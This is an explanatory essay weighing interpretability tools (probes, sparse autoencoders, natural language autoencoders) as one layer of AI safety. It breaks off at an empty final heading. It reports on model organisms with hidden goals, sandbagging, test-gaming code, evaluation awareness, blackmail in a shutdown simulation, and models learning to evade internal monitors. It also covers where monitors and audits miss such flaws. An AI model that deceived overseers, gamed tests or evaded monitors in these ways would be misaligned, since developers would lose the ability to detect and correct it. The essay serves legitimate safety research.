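# The case for interpretability as a safety strategy, and where its defenders and skeptics still disagree

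## What interpretability is, and why some researchers doubt it as a safety strategy

Interpretability research studies how an AI model arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. A large language model such as GPT-4 or Claude is a neural network, which is a very long series of arithmetic operations. An automated training process determines the settings of these operations, called weights. Engineers don't write the rules the network follows, so they have no design document to consult, but whoever runs the network can record every number in it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the resulting hope that researchers might find the parts of a network responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious strand of the field, tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of the computations that produce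 it.

Researchers connect interpretability to safety mainly because they worry about deception. A capable model that had learned to mislead its developers could give reassuring answers to any question they asked, so its answers would be poor evidence of what it would do once in use. Its internal computations might be harder to fake, so studying them could give developers better evidence.

### Layers, activations and features

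A hypothetical network described by Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, is useful for learning the vocabulary. He described it in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue that Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) published on the forum LessWrong. A user types "draw me a giraffe" and the network draws a giraffe. It has sixty layers, each of which does arithmetic on numbers from the previous layer and passes on the results. The first thirty layers turn the request into fifty quantities, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the other thirty turn those quantities into a picture.

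A network's activations at a layer are the numbers it computes there while handling a request. A feature is a property, such as furriness or size, that some pattern in the activations represents. In a real language model, a feature rarely corresponds to a single number. Many features seem to share the same numbers, which researchers call superposition. They therefore look for directions (particular mixtures of many numbers) instead of inspecting the numbers one at a time. Even these basics are unsettled. Bushnaq, for example, thinks superposition is a confused concept.

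### What the tools take in and give out

White-box methods read or change a model's activations or weights. Five of them come up again and again in arguments about safety.

A probe is a small classifier. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. It then scores new activations for that one property, which the researchers had to choose in advance.

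A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. This changes the model's behaviour. For example, adding the "size" direction to Bushnaq's network would produce a bigger giraffe.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that represents an activation using a few features from a large dictionary, each meant to stand for one concept. Researchers don't choose the concepts beforehand, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually from the inputs that activate it.

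Circuit tracing takes a prompt and the features active on it, and maps which features cause which others on the way to the output. In the giraffe example, the map would run from the typed word through tail length and size to the lines of the drawing. A trained researcher still has to interpret these maps, as with the output of SAEs.

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, are the newest of the five. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one language model to describe an activation in plain prose and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a description must carry real information if the activation can be rebuilt from it. The description can still be false. Anthropic's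 summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example in which an NLA's description refers to a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to corroborate them by independent methods.

### Three jobs for safety

Because an audit takes place before release, the auditor can spend a long time searching a model for hidden goals or dangerous habits, and can use slow and expensive tools. Anthropic used NLAs in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

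A monitor runs while the model is in use, so it has to process a huge volume of text without raising so many false alarms that people ignore it. A probe adds only a little arithmetic, but NLAs are poorly suited to monitoring because they generate hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every activation they read. Anthropic considers it impractical to run them over every token of a long transcript.

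Researchers explain a behaviour after somebody has noticed it. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data that caused this.

How reliable an interpretability tool must be depends on the job. An auditor who finds one hidden goal has learned something important even if the tool fails on most attempts, but a monitor that failed that often would be close to useless.

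### Testing without looking inside

To judge whether interpretability helps, researchers have to compare it with what they could have learned otherwise. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. The simplest is to write prompts and read the replies, but testers can also sample one prompt many times, or ask many copies of a model the same question and look for contradictions. Getting a model to reveal what it knows or would do by prompting or sampling it differently is called elicitation. Testers also build elaborate simulations. In one of Anthropic's, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer, and the testers watch for blackmail. The known weakness of such tests is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that behaves well in a test it has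 recognised may behave differently elsewhere.

Many models also write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. A person, or more often a second model, can read it for signs of bad intent. This is also a black-box method, because the reasoning is visible output. The method is only as reliable as the match between the written reasoning and the computation that produced the answer, and that match is sometimes poor.

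Researchers can't score these methods on ordinary models because nobody has a list of those models' flaws. They therefore create model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, investigators try to find the flaw without being told what it is. Anthropic ran one with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Without access to the training data, an auditor without NLAs identified the motivation less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, while an auditor with NLAs identified it 12% to 15% of the time. The improvement a tool gives over the same investigator without it is called uplift. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously. The gain is real, but the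 auditor with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time.

### The skeptics' case

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, wrote the best-known attack on the field, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He admitted there that he had erred towards overly strong claims so that readers would dispute precise points. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a related argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published in AI Frontiers. Another critic is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom the podcast Clearer Thinking introduced in an earlier interview as the head of Redwood's interpretability research. He took part in the 2023 dialogue and has since called the emphasis on interpretability as a safety strategy unreasonable.

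Skeptics differ in how much of interpretability they doubt. Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize mechanistic interpretability, the bottom-up search for neurons and circuits. They recommend representation engineering, which identifies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, and so includes much of what probes and steering vectors do. Segerie doubts nearly every use of a model's internals for safety, though he found some promise in methods that locate a model's goal and redirect it.

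The simplest objection is that interpretability tools miss real problems. Segerie pointed to a 2019 method for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour) that detects around 90% of them. Missing one in ten is a lot for a check that is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Hiscott give a reason to expect misses from any explanation a person can follow. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes and such an explanation fills perhaps a paragraph, so it has to leave out the rare cases, which is often where the risk lies.

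Some researchers have hoped that, if tools improve enough to list every feature in a model, they could certify the model by checking the list for anything dangerous, an idea known as enumerative safety. In 2023 Segerie thought this hopeless. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that would misuse guns or to one that merely recognises them, and dangerous properties such as skill at hacking belong to the whole system rather than to any single feature. He has since said he was too confident, because SAEs worked better than he had expected, though he still found it very unclear how anyone would build such a safety argument on them. He also made an argument in 2023 that came from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A deceptive model need not be planning any deception during an audit, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. It might form the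 plan only when an opportunity arrives, in which case the audit could find no sign of deception. This is a strong argument against concluding from a clean audit that a model is safe, but it counts equally against black-box tests, which would also miss the deception if the tester never presented the opportunity.

Explanations are also partial, and participants in the 2023 dialogue tried to estimate how much they leave out. The researchers replace a component of the model with a simplified version that does only what the explanation claims, then measure how much of the model's predictive performance survives, compared with replacing the component by its average output. Induction heads are components that continue a repeated sequence (after "A B" and then a second "A", they favour "B"). Participants estimated that the simple explanation of these heads recovered about 10% to 20%. The best example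 anyone offered was a component of GPT-2 Small, an early model, that suppresses needless copying. The explanation of that component recovered 77%, and a more specific version recovered 30% to 40%.

Greenblatt wanted explanations to cover close to 99% of a model's performance. By a rough estimate in the dialogue, losing just 2% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a crude word-frequency baseline, would bring it down to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that covers 90% of a strong model's performance might therefore cover only what weaker and safer models could already do, and leave out everything worth worrying about. The reply in the dialogue was that an incomplete explanation can still be useful, and that the difference between two models probably lies in a few crucial places where the stronger one gets the answer right. But this helps only if researchers have explained those places,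 and they cannot tell from the percentage whether they have.

Bushnaq built his drawing network to make a deeper version of this complaint. An SAE trained on its later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one would find "fat giraffe". But those layers have no separate representation of a giraffe, only settings for attributes such as size and furriness, so the features would describe the data rather than the network's computation. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, answered with an experiment. He and his collaborators trained SAEs on a small language model and on the same model with its weights scrambled. The features from the scrambled model looked far worse, and most showed no pattern, so the good features depend on something the model learned. Marks presented the test as only a partial answer, and it does not establish that the model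 computes with the concepts people see in the features.

Some skeptics also argue that simpler methods work as well. Segerie argued that, whatever the goal, researchers would probably do better to pursue it by means other than interpretability. He predicted that if Google DeepMind ever announced deception in one of its models, ordinary prompting would most likely have found it. He also described using interpretability to audit for deception as out of reach, but later conceded that this was a little too strong and said instead that auditing without interpretability was much simpler. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Google DeepMind's finding that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. How strongly this finding counts against interpretability depends on the baseline. The outline of Robert Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability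 at Google DeepMind, lists as one lesson that probes beat fancier techniques. Since probes are also a white-box method, results of this kind are evidence against elaborate tools but not against looking inside a model.

The skeptics also disagree about what to use instead. Segerie put his hopes in the chain of thought. He gave about a 60% chance to the hypothesis that the first dangerous systems would have to reason in readable text. Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypothesis, gave it 20%. Shlegeris likes reading the chain of thought where it is available, but he thinks it reasonably likely that the systems that matter most will reason in a form people cannot read, and he prefers safeguards that would still work in that case.

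The last objection is that too much effort goes into interpretability. Segerie counted 14 interpretability projects out of 16 at the end of one training programme for safety researchers in June 2023, and thought many of those people would do more good elsewhere. Hendrycks and Hiscott want fewer resources for mechanistic interpretability, and Shlegeris shares the general objection. Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented under Segerie's post, considered this the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs create possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He has a point that they are hard to forecast, but the same could be said of almost any young field, so it gives no reason to prefer interpretability.

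### Three replies

Defenders of interpretability concede some of this. Nanda, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about his change of mind, no longer expects interpretability to be a complete solution. He argues that a partly reliable tool still adds protection as one of several safeguards. This is true only if the tool catches at least some problems that the other safeguards miss.

Defenders also reply that the methods are improving fast, so a judgment from 2023 or 2025 may already be out of date. NLAs, for instance, appeared a year after Hendrycks and Hiscott's article. The question is whether the tools are catching up with the models they are supposed to explain and getting better at the tasks that safety requires.

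The boldest reply is that some evidence exists only inside the model. In Anthropic's blackmail simulation, NLA descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, in transcripts where it had written nothing to that effect. If these descriptions are accurate, and if no better prompt could have elicited the same information, then black-box testing misses evidence that only white-box methods can find.

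## The argument that a partly reliable tool still adds safety

Defenders who say that a partly reliable tool can still add protection are borrowing an engineering idea called defence in depth. In its official definition, *Defense in depth*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says a nuclear plant should have several independent and redundant layers of protection, so that its safety never rests on one layer alone, however robust. The NRC (2016) treats redundancy and independence as separate principles. Redundancy means that more than one component does the same job, as when a plant has several pumps. Independence matters because pumps that share a power cable will all stop if the cable fails.

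AI developers have taken up the idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only where the holes in all the slices line up. The report also gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which don't fully prevent infection individually but together reduce the risk a lot. For an AI model, the layers might include tests before release, a monitor that reads the chain of thought, and a probe on the activations.

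### Sufficient, necessary or useful

People who argue about interpretability often confuse three claims. The first is that interpretability is sufficient, so developers could trust any model that passed a good enough internal inspection. The second is that it is necessary, because no set of safeguards could be reliable enough without it. The third and most modest is that it is useful, because adding it to other safeguards lowers the risk.

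Showing that interpretability is sufficient for safety takes different evidence from showing that it is useful. Segerie's example of a detector that misses one backdoor in ten is a good reason not to rely on that detector alone, but it is a weak argument against using it, since most developers would be glad of an extra check that caught the other nine. Greenblatt's demand that explanations cover close to 99% of a model's performance matters much less to somebody who wants an extra check than to somebody who wants to certify a model from its internals.

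People usually argue that interpretability is necessary because a deceptive model could fake its outputs more easily than its internal computations. A reader commenting on a post by Nanda put part of this more formally, saying that if a safe model and a dangerous one give identical results on every test, the tests cannot distinguish them. The reader added that this problem arises because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A model that behaved safely on every possible input would be safe. This is a limit of black-box testing, but it doesn't show that internal inspection can do better.

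### Nanda's argument

That post is the best-known defence of interpretability as one layer among several. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, denied that interpretability is either sufficient or necessary, and argued that it is useful. He wrote it in May 2025 in a personal capacity rather than for Google DeepMind. His argument has four premises:

1. No known method, white-box or black-box, offers a highly reliable way to test or monitor superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
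2. Demanding high reliability of only one kind of method is therefore an isolated demand for rigour. It is unfair to dismiss black-box testing for falling short while assuming that interpretability won't, or the other way round.
3. Imperfect safeguards still raise the chance of catching a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend).
4. Protection against systems weaker than superintelligence is valuable in itself, because those systems may already be dangerous.

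He concluded that developers should build the best collection of imperfect safeguards they can, with interpretability among them.

Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he wasn't sure how best to define it. He doubted that interpretability would reach that level, for several reasons. Researchers have no independent way to check what a model is really computing, so they struggle to measure how much their tools miss. Models also seem to contain many odd rules of thumb and half-learned habits alongside the tidy structure researchers like to study. And a clever model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them. One commenter mentioned a probe that seemed to detect strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations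 of models in unfamiliar situations.

Nanda said he was not that confident in this forecast about future research. In particular, he didn't feel able to predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover if they arrived before superintelligence.

Another commenter doubted that white-box and black-box methods are equally flawed, because companies take much more care to make their models sound like friendly assistants than researchers do when they build model organisms. Asking a model about its hidden goals might therefore work on a model organism and fail on a commercial model, whose internals would be a better guide. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had tried to pick black-box ideas that could survive this kind of training, such as editing a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it. If the commenter is right, the methods are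 less alike than Nanda suggested, but the case for an internal layer is stronger.

The premise about weaker systems draws heavily on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. Nanda expects early powerful systems to be much easier to check than superintelligence, but said interpretability was probably not his first choice for checking them because reading the chain of thought looked like an easier win. He later told 80,000 Hours that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would be incredibly helpful. He compared a guarantee that a model isn't deceptive to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you.

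Nanda wrote the post partly in answer to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wanted to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He later added a correction saying that, on closer reading, Amodei had not explicitly claimed this, and that Nanda himself used to believe it, but he stood by the rest of the post.

The correction is fair. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" that would reveal a wide range of problems, but he wanted developers to use it alongside other techniques, and he said in a footnote that interpretability was not the only tool for reducing risk. He did come close to calling it necessary when he wrote that dealing with the risks of misalignment will require seeing inside models much more clearly than anyone can today. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably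 detect most model problems by 2027, which is ambitious but well short of 99.9%.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Researchers can show that a model is deceptive with one convincing example, but to show that it is not, they need good reason to think they would have found any deception. Nanda is more optimistic about the first task, and thinks a failed search is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive. He asked how much of a model researchers would have to understand before they could rule deception out, and whether 90%, 99% or even 99.99% would be enough.

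Other kinds of testing have the same weakness. In red-teaming, for example, people deliberately attack a model to find its faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the risks may still be high even if a red team finds none, because bugs often escape detection, especially when the team has limited access or resources.

A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Nanda answered that "understood" would need a stricter meaning than it has now. For example, when an SAE rebuilds an activation from its features, the rebuilt version could carry information that nobody has noticed. He also worried that many pieces that make sense separately could combine into something unexpected. He mainly doubted whether anybody could reach 99.9%, and the explanations in the 2023 dialogue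 fell far short of that.

An extra layer adds safety whenever it finds a flaw that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, even if it can't rule out other flaws. Suppose an alarm that monitors a model's internals fires on half of all models with a serious hidden flaw and never on a sound one. A developer checks 100 models, ten of which are flawed. The alarm fires on five of the flawed models, so the developer can investigate them before release. If the other safeguards would have missed those five, the alarm provides a large gain in safety even though it misses half of the flawed models.

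The alarm stays silent on 95 models, five of which are flawed. Silence therefore lowers the chance that a particular model is flawed from 10% to about 5%. That gives the developer some reassurance, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. Repeating the check won't help if the alarm misses the same five models each time.

A real developer would have even less reason for comfort, because nobody would know what share of real problems the alarm catches. Researchers would have to estimate it from model organisms with planted flaws, and a flaw that arose naturally in a more capable model might look quite different inside. If the alarm caught half of the planted flaws and none of the natural ones, its silence would be no evidence that a model was free of natural flaws. An alarm for deception may also not go off when a model does harm without deceiving anyone.

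The argument for layers works only if developers keep the other layers, and the alarm could even make the developer less safe if it replaced a better test. One researcher who replied to Nanda worried that people would trust their tools too much to catch everything and would make decisions on that basis. If the developer in the example already had a behavioural test that caught six of the ten flawed models, and dropped it because the new alarm seemed more scientific, the developer would catch five instead of six.

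### What another layer costs

One objection is that safeguards take money and attention. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, and note that a higher tax gives developers more reason to skip the safeguards. The tax matters most for monitors. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if a monitor made Gemini twice as expensive to run, Google would need twice the budget to run it.

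He replies that some internal checks are very cheap. A probe could screen everything, and the developer could call a more expensive check, such as a second model that reads the chain of thought, only when the probe fires. This saves a lot of money but gives up much of the protection expected in the Swiss cheese picture. When both checks examine everything, a problem escapes only if both miss it, but in this arrangement it escapes if either one does. The developer could rely less on the probe, and still save money, by also running the expensive check on a sample of the traffic that the probe had passed.

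A commenter feared that researchers' interpretations would quickly go out of date if models kept learning after release. Nanda expected tools to break only if the later learning used a sizeable share of the total training compute, and he thought a developer who could afford that much extra training could also afford to update the tools regularly.

Researchers' time is harder to account for. Nanda's argument shows that interpretability has some value, but the field could still have too many people in it. His team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards work that it can test on today's models, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025). This should make it easier to tell which tools are worth the time spent on them.

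### Whether internal evidence would convince anyone

Shlegeris agreed with most of Nanda's post, but commented that finding deceptive AI is only one of several goals. A developer might also need to convince other people that it has found deceptive AI, and Shlegeris was somewhat sceptical that evidence from a model's internals could do this. Or the developer might want to safely use a model it knows is scheming. He thought interpretability doesn't obviously help much with either goal, which makes it a worse target for research.

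Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers a deception probe that fires more often when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape. The post argues that even if theory and experiment strongly supported the probe, this result would not persuade the relevant people to take drastic action. They would need to see behaviour that many people can understand. The post applies the same reasoning to methods that decode a model's hidden reasoning, so the objection also applies to an NLA's descriptions, even though they are readable.

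Amodei, by contrast, thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, and that such evidence might just be enough to make a slowdown possible. Neither side has tested its prediction, but Redwood's seems more plausible for an isolated probe result, because a government or board would have to make a very expensive decision based on a score that few of its members could check.

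Still, internal evidence can be useful without persuading outsiders, because a developer's own researchers can use it to decide which models to examine more closely. Redwood Research accepts in *To be legible* that internal techniques could be quite useful for helping researchers find behavioural evidence. Nanda makes a similar point about puzzling incidents, where an internal tool may suggest an explanation that researchers can check by other means. The objection therefore limits what an alarm can achieve alone, but it doesn't defeat the case for having one. Shlegeris's point about using a model that developers know to be scheming is harder to answer, because those developers have already found the problem and now need a way to contain it.

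### Layers that might fail together

Nanda claimed that an internal check adds value even if it is no more accurate than other checks, as long as it carries some information and its errors are not too closely correlated with theirs. The second condition is important because ten safeguards that always fail together protect no better than one.

Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by seven alignment techniques, by reasoning about the methods rather than running experiments. They considered seven conditions that might defeat the techniques and judged which techniques each condition threatens. They used representation engineering as their example of interpretability and judged it vulnerable to two of the conditions. They judged reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, vulnerable to five. They concluded that their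 analysis tentatively supports Nanda's view of interpretability as one layer.

However, one of the two conditions is that a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Dung and Mai think this pretence could also defeat human feedback and most of the other techniques, and it is the case in which developers would most want an internal check to work. They allow that sufficiently advanced mechanistic interpretability might detect the pretence, but say nobody can guarantee that it would. They also assessed representation engineering mainly as a way to change a model's behaviour, so their analysis is less informative about how well a probe would work as an alarm.

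The other condition is that a model draws the wrong lesson from alignment training. If developers train a model against an internal measure of deception, it may learn to deceive more effectively instead of becoming honest. Amodei therefore recommends treating interpretability like a hidden test. He says developers should be very hesitant to train production models on its results, because doing so would destroy its independence as a check. This precaution would keep developers from creating a shared weakness by accident, but a model could still have a flaw that neither its behaviour nor its internals reveal. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to run internal and behavioural checks on the same flawed models and compare which models each check misses.

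## Whether internal and behavioural checks miss the same cases

Suppose a developer has 100 models with serious hidden flaws. A behavioural test misses 30 of them and an internal check misses 50. The developer can't work out from these miss rates how many models will get past both checks. If the internal check catches half of the 30 models that the behavioural test missed, 15 get through. If it catches none of them, all 30 get through and the developer has gained nothing from the internal check, even though it caught 50 flawed models.

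Two checks fail independently if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Let b be the miss rate of the behavioural test, w the miss rate of the white-box check, and φ the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they fail independently and positive if they tend to fail together. The share of flaws that gets past both is then

P(both miss) = bw + φ√(b(1−b)w(1−w))

The term bw is the share that would get through if the checks failed independently, and the rest of the formula adds the cost of failing together. With b = 0.3 and w = 0.5, the square root is about 0.23, which gives these results:

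| φ | Flawed models that pass both checks, out of 100 | Behavioural misses that the internal check catches, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.4 | about 24 | about 6 |
| about 0.65 | 30 | 0 |

In this example φ can't go above about 0.65, because the checks can't both miss more than the 30 models that the behavioural test misses. φ can also be negative, if the internal check catches a larger share of the models that the behavioural test misses than of the models that the test catches.

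The developer needs to know how often the internal check catches flawed models that the behavioural test missed, and a tool's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to this. Another internal tool might catch only 20 of the 100 flawed models, with 12 of those among the 30 that the behavioural test missed. Together, the behavioural test and this tool would miss 18 flawed models. The behavioural test and the tool that catches 50 would miss about 24 if φ is 0.4, so a developer who already runs the behavioural test would do better to add the tool that catches only 20.

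### Counting false alarms

A developer that investigates whenever either check fires has to investigate the false alarms from both. Suppose a behavioural monitor and an internal monitor each fire on 1% of harmless conversations, and that 10 conversations in 10,000 contain a real problem. With the miss rates above, the behavioural monitor alone catches 7 problems and raises about 100 false alarms. If the monitors' misses and false alarms are both independent, adding the internal monitor increases the average number of problems caught to 8.5 and the number of false alarms to about 199. Staff then have to investigate almost 100 more false alarms to find one or two more real problems.

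That could still be worthwhile, but the developer could also have made the behavioural monitor sensitive enough to raise 199 false alarms by itself. If it then caught nine problems, the internal monitor would have been a waste of money. A fair comparison therefore gives both options the same number of false alarms. This is especially important when real problems are rare, because nearly all the alarms are then false and staff time limits the system. Acting only when both monitors fire would cut the false alarms to about one, but would catch only 3.5 problems on average.

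The more often a monitor checks an agent during a long task, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 22.6% after five independent checks, 40.1% after ten and 64.2% after twenty. A developer may also struggle to keep the false-alarm rate at its intended level. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% for a monitor that used activations and 20.0% for one that used both activations and text. Researchers who reported only the cases caught at those thresholds could mistake the effect of extra alarms for the benefit of a second monitor.

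### Why both checks might miss the same flaw

As with Hubinger's cleaning robot, neither kind of check can find a deception that no prompt has set off. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a model that steered questions about hardware towards a fictional company called Bird Labs when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. It denied doing so when asked. With free users it behaved normally. The researchers' probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flagged 2% of the denials to free users, which is no better than chance. A behavioural tester who posed as a free user would have found nothing either.

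The researchers suggest that when the model talks to free users, it may not believe it has the hidden goal. The probe would then be working correctly, but an auditor relying on it would still miss the flaw. They offer a similar explanation for their probe's failure on a model called math-sandbagger (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming). The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer, was only 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

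Evaluation awareness could defeat both checks. If a model behaves well and tells no lies during a test it has recognised, neither a behavioural test nor a lie-detecting probe has anything to find. A probe that detects whether the model has recognised the test might still help, but the developer would have to train it separately.

Training labels can also lead a probe to miss the same cases as a behavioural check. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to pick out conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled both the training and the test data. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may simply have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labelling of what counts as high stakes. If so, a probe could repeat GPT-4o's mistakes and the test would mark them as correct.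 People who labelled some of the examples mostly agreed with GPT-4o, which makes this less of a worry, but they also judged from the text and could have missed the same things.

Investigators tend to bring the same hypotheses to both internal and behavioural checks, so a team that has never thought of a particular danger will write neither a test nor a probe for it.

Even when a tool such as an SAE turns up something unexpected, the investigator may not recognise what it means. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator various tools for finding behaviours they had planted in models. One model, when given impossible programming problems, wrote code that only returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking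 generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. A black-box tool produced summaries that described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. A better tool would not have helped much in either case, because the investigator had the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis.

Amodei's warning about training models on interpretability results also has experimental support. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that a model trained against an internal monitor can learn to evade it.

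### Why they might miss different flaws

A text monitor uses a model's output and a probe uses its internal activations, which is the main reason to expect them to make different mistakes. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, only one of which was lying. With the chain of thought removed, a reader of the transcripts could not have told them apart. A probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

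This is good evidence that a probe can catch lies that don't show in the answer. It is weaker evidence that a probe can catch lies that every behavioural check would miss, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's chain of thought had already flagged. A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Across eight models with hidden goals, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for their most elaborate probe. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

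Gao objects more generally that a model's activations follow from its input by fixed arithmetic, so someone with the whole input and an unlimited ability to work out its consequences could learn nothing more from the activations. This is correct for any one model, but it doesn't apply to the two identical denials, because they came from models with different weights and readers can't tell from the transcript which model wrote it. Real text monitors also have limited ability. When a probe and a text monitor are used on the same model, the probe can add information only because the text monitor is limited, and this advantage could shrink as text monitors improve.

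Requests written in cipher are a plausible example of a case that behavioural checks miss and internal checks catch. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites work by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did. A text monitor may not read the cipher, but the model under attack has to decode it to comply, and presumably represents the meaning in its activations when it does.

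Text monitors can sometimes tell false replies from true ones even when the wording is identical, however. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest that the research group entered in July 2026, describes an experiment with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B reliably answered half of them correctly and the other half incorrectly. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Other language models, acting as judges, still distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew, which works because language models learn from much of the same text. This method would be little use against a hidden goal that the judge has no reason to know about.

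A probe can also detect something that a model's words leave out and still miss the failures that matter. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) inserted errors into the material that five models were reasoning from. A probe detected the errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, while the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were wrong. But the probe's score didn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer, so it would have been little help in deciding which answers to reject.

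### What audits show about overlap

AuditBench gives some direct evidence about which hidden behaviours each kind of tool finds. Its investigator could always chat with the model, and most tests added one tool. The difference between the results with and without a tool therefore roughly measures what the tool catches that ordinary questioning misses. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of tool and model.

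Internal tools made a large difference for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed particular laws. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, in 8 when it also had an SAE, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations in plain language. But two black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each. Both had a helper model write a wide range of prompts. One tool supplied the first words of the model's answer, and the other gave the model raw text to continue. Internal tools would have added almost nothing for a developer who already used either of these.

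None of the internal tools helped expose another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed it either. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test.

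That comparison may be unfair to white-box methods. Three of the five white-box tools, including the SAE and the activation oracle, analysed activations from only 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that depends on who the user is might not show up in those activations. If so, the tools failed because of the prompts. Running them on more varied conversations might help, but the internal check would then depend on thinking of the right prompts, as a behavioural test does.

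Black-box tools also differ from one another in what they miss. One model had a habit of deferring to users who were wrong. The investigator found this habit in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through long simulated scenarios, and in 17 with chat alone. Another model withheld information to protect animals, which the investigator found in 37 of 64 runs with Petri and in 60 with chat alone. Two behavioural tests can therefore complement each other, so a developer who wants checks that fail independently should consider a second behavioural test as well as an internal one.

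The Petri results also show that an extra tool can make an audit worse. With Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and many of those questions pursued ideas from the summaries. The formula for combined misses assumes that each check works equally well with or without the other. If one investigator has to split limited time between them, the two together can miss more than the better one would alone.

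### What combined monitors show

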